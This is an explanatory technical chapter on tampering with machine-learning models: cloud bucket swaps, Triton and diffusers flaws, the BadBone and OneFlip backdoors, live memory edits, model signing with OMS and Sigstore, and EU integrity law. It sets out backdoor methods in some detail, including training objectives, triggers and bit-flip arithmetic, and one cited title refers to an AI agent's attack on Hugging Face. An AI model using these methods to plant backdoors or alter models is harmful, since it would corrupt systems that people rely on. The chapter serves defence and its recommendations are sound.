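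An attacker who wanted to add a backdoor instead would have had about 1.7 seconds between detecting the upload and Vertex AI reading the file. That is too short to retrain the model, but subnet replacement only involves writing prepared numbers into known positions. The attacker might manage this with a 14-megabyte MobileNetV2, but would probably struggle to download, change and replace a 500-megabyte VGG-16 in time.

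The flaw affected versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library, the newest when Unit 42 tested it. It did not affect developers who always named their own bucket. Google added random characters to the bucket name in March 2026, then added a check of the bucket's owner in version 1.148.0 in April. Unit 42 saw no sign that criminals had used the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A hash recorded before the upload would also have exposed the swap, provided the serving program checked it before loading the model.

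### Taking over the model server

An attacker who can't change the stored file may still be able to take over the program that loads it. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is a popular open-source program that runs models from all the major machine learning frameworks. Researchers at the security company Wiz found three flaws that together could let an attacker take control of a Triton server over the network without logging in.

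Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains most of the attack. In one part of Triton, two processes exchange data through a private area of memory. An oversized request triggered an error message that included the name of this area. Triton also lets users name their own memory area to exchange large inputs, such as pictures, faster. It didn't check whether the name belonged to a user's area or to its own private one. An attacker could therefore submit the leaked name and use ordinary requests to read and change Triton's internal data. Wiz withheld the details of how to get from there to full control.

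Wiz lists manipulated answers among the possible consequences, and OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), a public database entry on the main flaw, lists data tampering. Neither describes a test in which someone altered a model. Such tampering is still plausible, because an intruder who controls the serving program can change the weights in memory or rewrite the answers, and can turn off any hash check on that server.

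NVIDIA used version 25.07 to fix the flaws and published its security bulletin on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported them. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), which refers to the same bulletin, describes a flaw that requires no login and, combined with others, lets an attacker run code as root, the administrator account.

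How far such an intrusion spreads depends on the server's cloud permissions. If one of the hard-hat company's servers can only read from the model's bucket, the altered copy disappears when the platform replaces that server. If it can also write to the bucket, the intruder can overwrite the stored model, and the other 39 servers will load the altered version when they restart.

### A check on one version and a load of another

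In 2026, researchers found a flaw in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image-generation models, which has about 7 million downloads a month. Image recognition software can have the same kind of flaw.

Some model repositories include their own code, which the diffusers library is supposed to run only if the user has explicitly allowed it. The library downloaded the model's configuration file and checked it for a reference to such code. If it found none, it downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request and read the configuration again from the new copy. Both requests fetched the newest version, so if someone changed the repository between the two requests, the library checked the old version and ran code from the new one. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

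Zaban and Shani (2026) measured the gap between the two requests at about 0.3 seconds in *FaceHugger*. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.5 seconds. An attacker with write access to a repository couldn't reliably time a change to fall within this gap for a chosen victim, but could change a popular repository repeatedly and catch some users by chance.

Suppose the attacker switches to a harmful version once a minute and quickly switches back. A download that starts at a random moment has a 0.3 / 60, or 0.5 percent, chance of spanning the switch. With 10,000 new downloads a day, the harmful code would run on about 50 machines. Users who already had all the files were not at risk, because the library skipped the second request.

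Other flaws in diffusers did not depend on timing. Zaban and Shani found that the loader treated a file with a particular name as program code, although the check ignored that file. A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more ways around the check. Two involved models already on disk, for which the check never ran because it was part of the download function.

Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, released in April 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani reported a similar gap in Transformers, another Hugging Face library, and Hugging Face acknowledged the report. That gap affects users who have already allowed a repository's code.

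Requesting one fixed version closes this kind of gap because every request returns the same files. This includes the case where a program hashes a model's weights and then downloads them again.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Its later, more detailed timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states that the intrusion affected no customer-facing models. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash before July could check this for their own model.

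### BadBone: a backdoor that waits for the customer

Downloading the exact file a publisher released doesn't protect customers if the publisher is the attacker. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in an image backbone, a general-purpose network that customers adapt to their own tasks. The backdoor stays inactive until a customer has adapted the model.

The attack targets visual prompt learning, which adapts a backbone to a new task without changing its weights. The customer trains a coloured border, 30 pixels wide in these experiments, and adds it to every picture so that the backbone's answers suit the new task. The customer also gives the backbone's categories new meanings. For example, "tench" might stand for the digit 0 in a system for reading house numbers.

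An attacker has to prepare for a border that doesn't exist yet. Yang and colleagues trained a border of their own on pictures like the customer's, retrained the backbone with that border in place, and then repeated both steps. The retraining made this sum as small as possible:

total error = error on pictures with the border and the trigger + error on pictures with the border only + error on the original pictures

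In the first term, the attacker's chosen answer counts as correct. The second term keeps the model accurate after adaptation, and the third keeps it accurate before adaptation. When the researchers left out the third term, accuracy on the original task fell from about 70 to 6 percent, which any customer would notice. The process took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor.

The trigger was a white square, 10 pixels wide, in the corner of a picture 224 pixels wide. With a ResNet50 adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.7 percent of triggered pictures, while a clean model gave the attacker's answer for 12.4 percent of the same pictures. For triggered pictures without a border, the success rate was 0.10 percent, the same as for a clean model.

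The altered ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2 to 72.0 percent, or about 2,000 extra mistakes on the 50,000 standard test pictures. Yang and colleagues consider its usefulness well preserved, but a customer who expected an ordinary ResNet50 could notice the drop. A malicious supplier could avoid suspicion by presenting the model as its own product and publishing the lower figure. Accuracy on the customer's task rose from 51.6 to 91.0 percent, because the attacker had already trained the backbone on similar pictures. This would make the altered model look like a good choice.

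The attacker's pictures have to resemble the customer's. In another test, the researchers prepared a smaller network, ResNet18, with pictures from a different collection of animals and vehicles, and the trigger still worked 97.6 percent of the time. With photographs of faces, it worked 79.3 percent of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, barely better than guessing among ten categories.

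Yang and colleagues tried three defences that detect backdoors and three that remove them. They ran the detectors on six altered models, two each of the networks ResNet18, ResNet50 and BiT. One version of each network had a backdoor that forces a chosen answer, and the other had a backdoor that causes any wrong answer.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small patch that forces one answer | Rated all six models clean |
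| ABS | Stimulates parts of the network to find any that control the answer | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Takes a vote among 50 classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each BiT model, at most 40% flagged any other |
| NAD | Retrains the model on clean pictures | ResNet50's attack success rate stayed at 99%, and accuracy fell from 91% to 82% |
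| CLP | Removes suspicious channels | Stopped the attack on ResNet18, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Tries to make the model unlearn the trigger | Failed on ResNet18, and accuracy fell from 78% to 14% |

The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the backdoor being inactive, since most defences look for a trigger that works on its own. But they describe running the three detectors on the adapted models, where the border was present and the trigger did work, so inactivity can't fully explain the poor results of Neural Cleanse and ABS. For the same reason, repeating those two checks after adaptation wouldn't have helped the customer.

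Nobody has recorded this attack in a deployed system, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The attack works only if the customer uses prompt learning. Ignoring the supplier's recommended meanings for the categories may make it less effective, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure by how much. The supplier's signature on a BadBone model would be valid, so the customer's main protection is to choose the supplier carefully.

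### Fixed versions

Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request a specific version of a repository by its commit hash, which depends on the contents of the files. Someone who takes over DentalAI's name can't produce a different model with the same commit hash, so the clinic's download would fail. A label such as "v1.0" doesn't give this protection, because the new owner can create the same one.

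The researchers also recommend scanning a model and then copying it to the company's own storage. Later deployments no longer depend on the public repository, and the company still has the model if the publisher deletes it.

Microsoft and NVIDIA give similar advice in a joint paper, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They recommend that, before testing how a model behaves, a company use the signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, the company should record this as an open risk. They also suggest watching for changes in the repositories that distribute the model.

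### Separate permissions for uploading and approving

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions it needs. The hard-hat company could apply this with two buckets. The upload program can add candidate models to the first bucket but has no access to the second. An engineer tests a candidate and approves its hash. A release program then copies the file with that hash into the second bucket, and the servers can only read from there.

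The approval has to include the candidate's hash. If it included only the filename, a thief with the upload program's key could replace the candidate after the engineer's test, and the release program would copy the replacement. This is the same gap between check and use as in diffusers, except that it could last for days.

| Stolen credential | If every account can write to one bucket | With two buckets and separate roles |
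|---|---|---|
| Upload program | Replaces the model in use | Submits a candidate but can't approve it |
| Server | Replaces the model in use | Reads the released model |
| Approving engineer | Replaces the model in use | Approves a candidate but can't upload one |
| Release program | Replaces the model in use | Replaces the model in use |
| Cloud administrator | Replaces the model in use | Grants themselves any permission they lack |

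A thief who steals the release program's key could still tamper with a model, so the servers should also compare each model's hash with the approved hash before loading it. The company has to keep the list of approved hashes somewhere the release program can't write to, or the thief could change both the model and the list.

### Immutable storage and access logs

Immutable storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file for a set period. Google Cloud Storage offers this as a retention policy for a bucket. Amazon S3 offers it as Object Lock, and in its strictest mode even the account owner can't remove the protection early.

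However, Object Lock protects each version of a file separately. An attacker with write permission can't destroy the locked model, but can upload a new version under the same name. A server that requests the file by name alone will get the newest version, which is the attacker's, so the company has to configure its servers to request the locked version by its ID. The lock is still useful for repairs because it guarantees that the original survives, but it also preserves an altered model if someone locks one by mistake.

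Access logs can show which account replaced a model and when, but companies often have to switch them on. By default, Amazon's CloudTrail records changes to a bucket's settings but not writes to individual files, and Google Cloud also leaves the equivalent storage logs off. With the logs on, the hard-hat company can set an alarm for any write to the second bucket that doesn't match a planned release. As with the husky server's audit log, the entries should be stored where the intruder can't delete them, such as in a separate cloud account.

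The swap in *Pickle in the Middle* took place in the attacker's bucket, so any storage log of it would have been in the attacker's project, where the victim could not see it. The victim could have detected the swap by logging the hash of each model the serving program loaded and comparing it with the hash of the original file.

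## OpenSSF Model Signing: how a signed model file works and where it fails

The hard-hat company can keep its own list of approved hashes because it trains the model and runs the servers. A clinic that downloads a cavity detector has no such list, so it needs another way to check that the files are the ones the developer released. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open standard for this check from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its file format. Wickens also worked on ShadowLogic, one of the attacks that such a check would catch.

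### One signature for all the files

A model is often a folder with several files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, people could combine signed files that don't belong together. For example, an attacker could pair the current weights with an old label file that lists the categories in a different order. The camera would then report bare heads as hard hats, even though every signature was valid.

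With OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the developer signs a manifest, which lists the model's files and their hashes, so one signature covers all the files.

Suppose the hard-hat model has two files. The weights file contains the numbers 2, 5 and 1, and the label file contains "hard hat", "bare head" and "nobody". A toy hash multiplies each item by its position and adds up the results, using the number of letters for each label:

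weights file: 1 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 15

label file: 1 × 7 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 41

The manifest therefore lists 15 for the weights and 41 for the labels. The developer hashes the manifest the same way, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, because the toy RSA key from the first section only works with numbers below 33:

1 × 15 + 2 × 41 = 97, which leaves 31

That private key was 7, so the developer raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder, 4, is the signature.

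The developer publishes the manifest and the signature in a separate signature file next to the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so the standard works with any format, and programs that don't support signatures can still load the model.

Before loading the model, the verifier checks the manifest. It cubes the signature to get 64, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 31, which matches the manifest's hash. It then hashes the files on the disk and compares the results with 15 and 41. Real manifests use a hash function such as SHA-256. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, manifests can list a hash for each portion of a very large file, so that a computer can check several portions at once.

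### Seven ways to tamper with the example

| What the attacker does | What the verifier finds | Does the model load? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the weight 5 to 7 | The weights file's hash is 19, but the manifest lists 15 | No |
| Swaps the first two labels | The label file's hash is 40, but the manifest lists 41 | No |
| Adds a third file | The manifest doesn't list this file | No, unless the verifier skips the file |
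| Changes the weight and edits the manifest to match | The manifest's hash is now 2, but the signature gives 31 | No |
| Also signs the edited manifest with their own key, and replaces the trusted public key | Everything matches | Yes |
| Disables the verifier | Nothing, because it doesn't run | Yes |
| Restores last year's signed model | Everything matches | Yes |

Missing files cause a failure too. Red Hat signed a language model and then deleted its configuration file, and the verifier rejected the model.

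An added file can be dangerous because some programs run any file with a particular name, as the Diffusers library did. The signing software lets developers leave chosen files out of the signature, such as a readme or the version history, and an attacker can change those without invalidating the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI also allows a verifier to check only the files it needs, which saves time if a repository offers the same model in several formats. The program then has to load only the files that the verifier has checked, or it could load an added file.

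The signature also doesn't cover anything outside the model's folder. If the gate's 80 percent threshold is in a configuration file elsewhere on the server, an attacker can lower it to 5 percent and the model will still pass verification. The developer can prevent this by moving the setting into the folder before signing.

### Key pairs, certificates and Sigstore

As with repackaged Android apps, a valid signature proves little unless the verifier knows whose key made it. The signature file can include a public key, but an attacker can put their own key there.

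With an ordinary key pair, the developer gives users the public key in advance. This suits the hard-hat company, which can install the key on its own servers. It is less convenient for a public model, because every user has to get the right key, and a new one whenever the developer changes it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the standard's software, describes how the developer can keep the private key in a hardware device that signs manifests without revealing the key.

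A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation. Users only need to trust the authority, and the developer can switch to a new key by getting a new certificate.

Sigstore, a free public signing service, replaces the long-lived private key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps. The developer, or the program that trains the model, logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a key to that login and lasts just long enough to sign one model. After signing, the software records the signature and certificate in a public log, where anyone can see them but no one can change existing entries. The signature file includes proof of the log entry, so users can still check the model after the certificate expires.

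| Method | What the verifier trusts | What a thief needs | What the developer does after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key pair | One public key | The private key | Tells every user to reject the key |
| Certificate | A certificate authority | The private key | Asks the authority to revoke the certificate |
| Sigstore | A named account, its login provider and Sigstore | Access to the account | Secures the account and tells users which log entries to reject |

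Sigstore's log doesn't stop a thief or a dishonest employee from signing an altered model in the company's name. The log records the signature, but someone has to check it to notice, and customers who load the model before then get the altered version. Sigstore therefore advises developers to watch the log for signatures made under their own identity. Companies that don't want to reveal their releases in a public log can run a private version of the service.

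### Fixing the signer's identity

Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so the verifier has to check that the signature came from a particular signer. If the hard-hat company accepts any valid signature, an attacker who can write to its storage bucket can sign an altered model with their own account, and the servers will load it without the attacker having to steal or replace a key.

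The software makes this mistake harder to make. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, signing works with default settings, but verification has no sensible defaults, so the user has to configure it. For a Sigstore signature, the user must enter the expected identity and login provider. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM email address.

Users also have to get the expected identity or key from a trustworthy source. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. If an attacker took over that service, they could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A company can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and using the saved copy to check later downloads.

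### Protecting the verifier

Like Husky AI's start-up check, the verifier and its list of trusted signers must be stored where an attacker can't change them. The hard-hat company could keep them on a separate machine that releases models to the 40 servers. An intruder who took over one server could then alter only that server's copy of the model.

The verifier also has to check the same bytes that the program loads. This is harder when the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), because the main processor usually checks the file before sending the weights to the GPU's separate memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) warns that an attacker with access to that memory, or to the connection, could alter the weights on the way. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) addresses this by hashing the weights after they arrive in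 the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the attacker can't interfere with the verifier, and their check would miss a change made in memory afterward.

### Old versions and stolen keys

The signature on an outdated model remains valid, just as it does on an outdated version of Android. Suppose version 3 of the hard-hat model mistook white caps for hard hats, and version 4 fixed this. If an attacker puts version 3 and its signature file back on the server, the verifier accepts them, and anyone in a white cap can open the gate.

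The verifier can prevent this the way Android does, by rejecting anything older than the newest version it has accepted. The developer must sign the version number too, or the attacker could change it from 3 to 5. OMS has a place for extra information, but Maruseac and colleagues listed support for it as future work when they introduced the format. A developer can instead put the number in a text file in the model's folder, because the manifest covers that file too.

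This rule prevents the company from going back to version 3 if version 4 turns out to be faulty. The developer can instead release the version 3 weights as version 5, with a new signature.

A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign any model with any version number. The developer has to revoke the key, and every verifier has to receive the revocation. A camera without an internet connection may keep accepting signatures from the stolen key for months. Revoking the key also makes verifiers reject the genuine models signed with it, so the developer has to sign those again. A reliable record of signing times, such as Sigstore's log, avoids this by letting verifiers reject only the signatures made after the theft.

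### A valid signature on a bad model

A model that already contained a backdoor when the developer signed it will also pass verification. The supplier of a BadBone model would know about the backdoor, but other developers may not. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. An employee who can alter a model before the company signs it doesn't have to break the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing the model at the end of training and again at publication. NVIDIA describes signing its models just before publication, which by itself doesn't protect them between training and publication.

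The SolarWinds attack shows the danger of signing too late. Attackers inserted malicious code into the software company's build process, and SolarWinds then signed the result itself and sent it to its customers. The coalition cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys, which it illustrates less well.

Developers can add signed claims about a model, for example that it scored 95 percent on a certain test. The signature proves who made the claim, but the claim can still be false. The coalition responds that customers who discover a false claim can stop trusting that developer. This works better with an established company than with a newly opened account.

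### Provenance before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking signatures before testing a model, which they sum up as "establish provenance before behavior". Help Net Security quotes the reason, which is that testing can show how a model behaves but not what it is. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced the joint guidance on 16 October 2026.

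The cases above support this advice, since ordinary test pictures rarely exposed the altered models that He and colleagues and Hoque and colleagues tried. Test results also apply only to the file tested. If the company records that file's hash with the results, it can later tell whether the model in use is the one that passed.

The second step, testing, is still necessary because it may be the only way for a customer to notice that the developer signed a bad model. NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for this step, on 1 December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. An index based on the same list of risks tests how models respond to harmful and legitimate requests, which suits a chatbot better than a camera that recognises hard hats.

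### Quantized and converted models

Developers quantize models for phones, which means rounding the weights to save space. Suppose all the weights are between −1 and 1, and the quantized version stores them as whole numbers from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.73 becomes 0.73 × 127 = 92.71, which rounds to 93. The model's answers barely change, but the file is different, so its hash is too. Converting a model to another format also changes the hash, even if every weight keeps its value, because the new format arranges the data differently.

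The original signature is therefore useless for the new file. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, whoever makes the new version should sign it. Before the hard-hat company quantizes another developer's network, it should verify the developer's signature. It should then test the quantized network and sign it with its own key. The company's servers have to trust that key for this model, because the developer never saw the quantized file and can't vouch for it.

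The test matters because some backdoors become active only after rounding. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance.

The company can include the original model's hash in what it signs, so that others can trace the quantized model back to it. They have to trust the company's claim, because two hashes can't show that one file was made from the other. But if the conversion always gives exactly the same result, an outsider with the original could repeat it and compare the result's hash with the quantized model's.

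If no such record exists, a tool can look for similarities in the weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes one that estimates whether two models share an origin. The tool works on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and relies on features that survive further training. It can't replace a signature, because a copy with a small backdoor has the same origin as the genuine model.

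A model must be signed again each time it changes. Spoczynski and Melara write that a company may have to verify dozens of variants of its models each day. This is manageable if the program that makes each variant also signs it. But that program then needs access to the signing key or account, which makes it a target for attackers.

### Signing and encryption

Signing doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying a model, whereas encryption scrambles the file so that only someone with the key can read it.

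Encryption is less useful against tampering when the key is on the machine that runs the model. An attacker who finds the key can decrypt the model, change it and encrypt it again, much as ERNW did with the hash in the Windows face database. Signing avoids this problem because the private key stays with the developer.

A company that wants to keep a model secret and detect tampering can sign the model, encrypt it for delivery and verify it after decryption. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a stricter form of encryption, from the company OPAQUE, that ties the weights to approved hardware. OPAQUE's public demonstration used simulated evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it doesn't show how well the approach works in practice.

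### How long verification takes

Checking the signature is quick, but hashing requires reading every byte of the model. *Modelstamp* (2026), a paper on a tool that checks models before loading them, reports typical times of 0.03 seconds for a file of about 10 megabytes and 3.3 seconds for one of about a gigabyte. At that speed, the check would take about 0.04 seconds for a 14-megabyte MobileNetV2 and about 1.5 seconds for a 500-megabyte VGG-16. This delay hardly matters when a server loads the model once at start-up, but repeating the check for every picture would slow the gate camera considerably.

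Large language models take longer. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights. Spoczynski and Melara expect a 100-gigabyte model to take several minutes. At *Modelstamp*'s speed, it would take about five minutes.

GPUs can speed up hashing by processing many parts of a model at once. With the hash function SHA3, Gan and Ghodsi's GPU program was up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The gain was much smaller with SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, claim that hashing on a GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That is more than a terabyte per second, which is roughly how fast they say a GPU can read its memory, so there would be hardly any time left for the hashing itself.

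For image recognition, then, speed is rarely a good reason to skip the check.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, a month before version 1.0 of the signing software came out. It uses DashCamNet as its example, a model that recognises objects such as cars and people in dashboard camera pictures. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge, but the customer still has to run the verifier because the badge doesn't protect the copy on their disk.

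*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software on 4 April and advised users to check the signature every time they use a model. The signature format followed in June.

In July, OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described an experiment with Kaggle in which developers uploaded models as usual and the site signed them automatically in the uploader's name. This spares developers most of the work of signing, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format. However, the signature proves only which account uploaded the model, so a thief who takes over the account can also get valid signatures. A stranger who registers a deleted account's name, as Saraf and Balassiano did on Hugging Face, might get them too, unless the site gives each account an identity that it never reuses. The case study says the standard was integrated into Kaggle,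 but the details it gives describe a prototype.

The Coalition for Secure AI published three maturity levels in September 2025. At the first level, a signature connects the model's files to their creator. At the second, signatures also connect each model to the ones it came from, such as a quantized model to its original. At the third, the developer signs detailed information about training and testing, and the customer's software uses it to decide whether a model may run. The signatures NVIDIA describes are at the first level, which is enough to expose all the edits to a published model file in the earlier cases.

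By late 2026, signing was available but far from universal. Version 1.1.1 of the software, from October 2025, was still labeled "alpha", meaning an early version. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups. In April 2026, Help Net Security reported that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from, and that companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance also covers what companies should do when a model has no signature.

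None of these organisations reports how often customers verify the signatures, which matters as much as how many models are signed. NVIDIA expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The purchase could affect model signing, because NVIDIA already signs its own models and would then control a repository with more than 2 million.

### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws require companies to protect the integrity of their systems, though neither prescribes signatures. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must protect stored data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, to a degree that fits the risk, and must have a secure way to distribute updates. The act doesn't single out model files, but weights and label lists are stored data, so a camera maker would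 have to consider them.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The integrity requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components. Systems that identify people from a distance without their active involvement are high-risk, but a face check that only confirms a claimed identity, such as one used to sign in to a PC, is not.

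These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A signature check would help a manufacturer show that it guards against unauthorised changes to a finished model, but it would do little about poisoned training data, which Article 15 also covers.

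## Rowhammer and live memory edits: changing a model after its file has been checked

A signature check at load time shows that the model file was genuine when the program read it. The program then works from a copy of the weights in memory, and may keep using that copy for weeks. Anyone who changes the copy can change the model's answers, while the file on disk still has the right hash and a valid signature.

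### Editing a running program

The "live trojan" attack by Costales and colleagues changes a network's weights inside a running program. The attacker needs administrator rights on the victim's machine, a copy of the weights and some training images. The attacker calculates new values for a few weights on their own computer, then runs a program on the victim's machine that writes those values into memory. The researchers built working versions for TensorFlow on Windows and Linux.

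The researchers changed only a small number of weights because their largest network takes up 184 megabytes, and intrusion detection systems might flag a download of that size. A thousand new weights take up only 4 kilobytes. The trigger was a small pattern of pixels near a corner of the picture.

| Task | Weights changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
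| Handwritten digits | 200 of 3.3 million | 99.24% | 98.39% | 98.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 of 45.9 million | 95.01% | 92.15% | 92.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 32,000 of 45.9 million | 95.01% | 93.68% | 98.53% |
| Steering a car | 100 of 2.1 million | 98.05% | 98.62% | 99.73% |

The 1,000 weights in the second row are 0.002 percent of the network. The attacker also needs little data. With only 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, the larger edit still worked 93.5 percent of the time, and accuracy fell to 91.3 percent.

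The steering results are less informative than they look. The network predicts an angle from a picture of the road, and the researchers counted any angle within about 30 degrees as correct. By that measure, the network predicted the attacker's right turn for a third of the pictures even before the attack.

An attacker with administrator access could overwrite the model file instead, but a memory edit takes effect without a restart, and checks of the stored file don't detect it, as in one version of the subnet replacement attack. But the edit disappears when the program restarts and loads the genuine file. An operator who restarts the program every night limits each edit to a day, though an intruder who still has access can repeat it.

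### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Rowhammer lets an attacker change memory without administrator rights. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. The chip refreshes every cell many times a second, which normally restores the charge before any bit changes. But if a program accesses the same rows often enough between two refreshes, the bit in a weak cell nearby can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

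The attacking program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, but the flipped bit may be in another program's memory. The operating system's permissions don't prevent this, because the attacking program never writes to that memory directly.

Manufacturers have made the problem worse by packing cells more tightly. According to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), flipping a bit took about 139,000 accesses in DDR3, an older type of PC memory, and about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Newer chips detect rows that are being accessed often and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that get past this protection.

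### One bit of one weight

Earlier Rowhammer backdoors required flipping from about ten to thousands of bits. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presented OneFlip, which needs only one flipped bit.

It targets networks that store each weight in 32 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the fraction. For a positive weight:

weight = 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

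A weight of 0.075 equals 2⁻⁴ × 1.2, so its stored exponent is 123, or 01111011 in binary. If the second 0 flips to 1, the exponent becomes 01111111, or 127, and the weight becomes 2⁰ × 1.2 = 1.2, which is 16 times as large. Flipping the first 0 instead would multiply the weight by about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would wreck the network.

OneFlip looks for a weight in the last layer that a single flip would raise to between 1 and 2. That is large for a weight in this layer, but too small to disturb most ordinary pictures. Suppose the weight links a number h inside the network to the score for "speed limit", and h is 0.1 for an ordinary stop sign:

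before the flip: 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.0075

after the flip: 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12

The attacker then calculates a faint pattern that raises h to 10 when added to a picture:

before the flip: 10 × 0.075 = 0.75

after the flip: 10 × 1.2 = 12

Adding 12 to the score is usually enough to make "speed limit" win. Johann chose a purple dot and then trained the network to respond to it, whereas OneFlip chooses the weight first and then designs a trigger to suit it. The trigger is a very faint pattern that covers much of the picture. The researchers added it to digital images, so their results don't show that it would work on a sticker in front of a camera.

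| Pictures | Network | Original accuracy | Clean accuracy drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 points | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories) | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 points | 99.93% |
| German traffic signs | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 points | 99.35% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 points | 99.33% |

The attack succeeded 99.6 percent of the time on average and reduced accuracy by an average of 0.06 points. The backdoor works only with both the flip and the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pattern alone produced the attacker's answer for 14 percent of pictures. The flip alone did so for 10 percent, the same rate as guessing among ten categories.

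### What OneFlip requires

The attacker needs a copy of the weights, a set of ordinary pictures (1,024 in the tests) and a program running on the same physical machine as the model. Preparing the attack took 24 minutes for CIFAR-10 and three days for ImageNet on an NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

The attack also requires weak memory cells in useful positions. Li and colleagues found 22,918 weak cells in two PCs, one with Samsung DDR3 memory and one with Hynix DDR4. About half could flip from 0 to 1, the direction this attack uses, and the same cells remained weak after a restart.

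An attack that needs only one bit is much more likely to find a memory cell it can use than one that needs several, as a rough calculation shows. Operating systems usually move memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. Suppose a PC has 10,000 cells that can flip from 0 to 1, spread evenly over those positions. The chance that at least one cell matches a particular bit of a page is about 26 percent. An attacker who needed ten particular bits would find a match for all of them about once in 600,000 tries. OneFlip needs only one of many suitable bits, and the CIFAR-10 network had at least 69 candidates for every category.

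The researchers nevertheless rate the practical risk as low, because many companies keep their models secret and an attacker may find it hard to get a program onto the right machine. The first reason doesn't apply to a company that uses a public model unchanged.

Updating the model also helps the defender. After the researchers trained their networks a little further, attacks prepared beforehand worked on average only 13 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2 percent on ImageNet. The best combinations still reached about 99 percent, but an attacker who hadn't seen the new weights would struggle to identify them.

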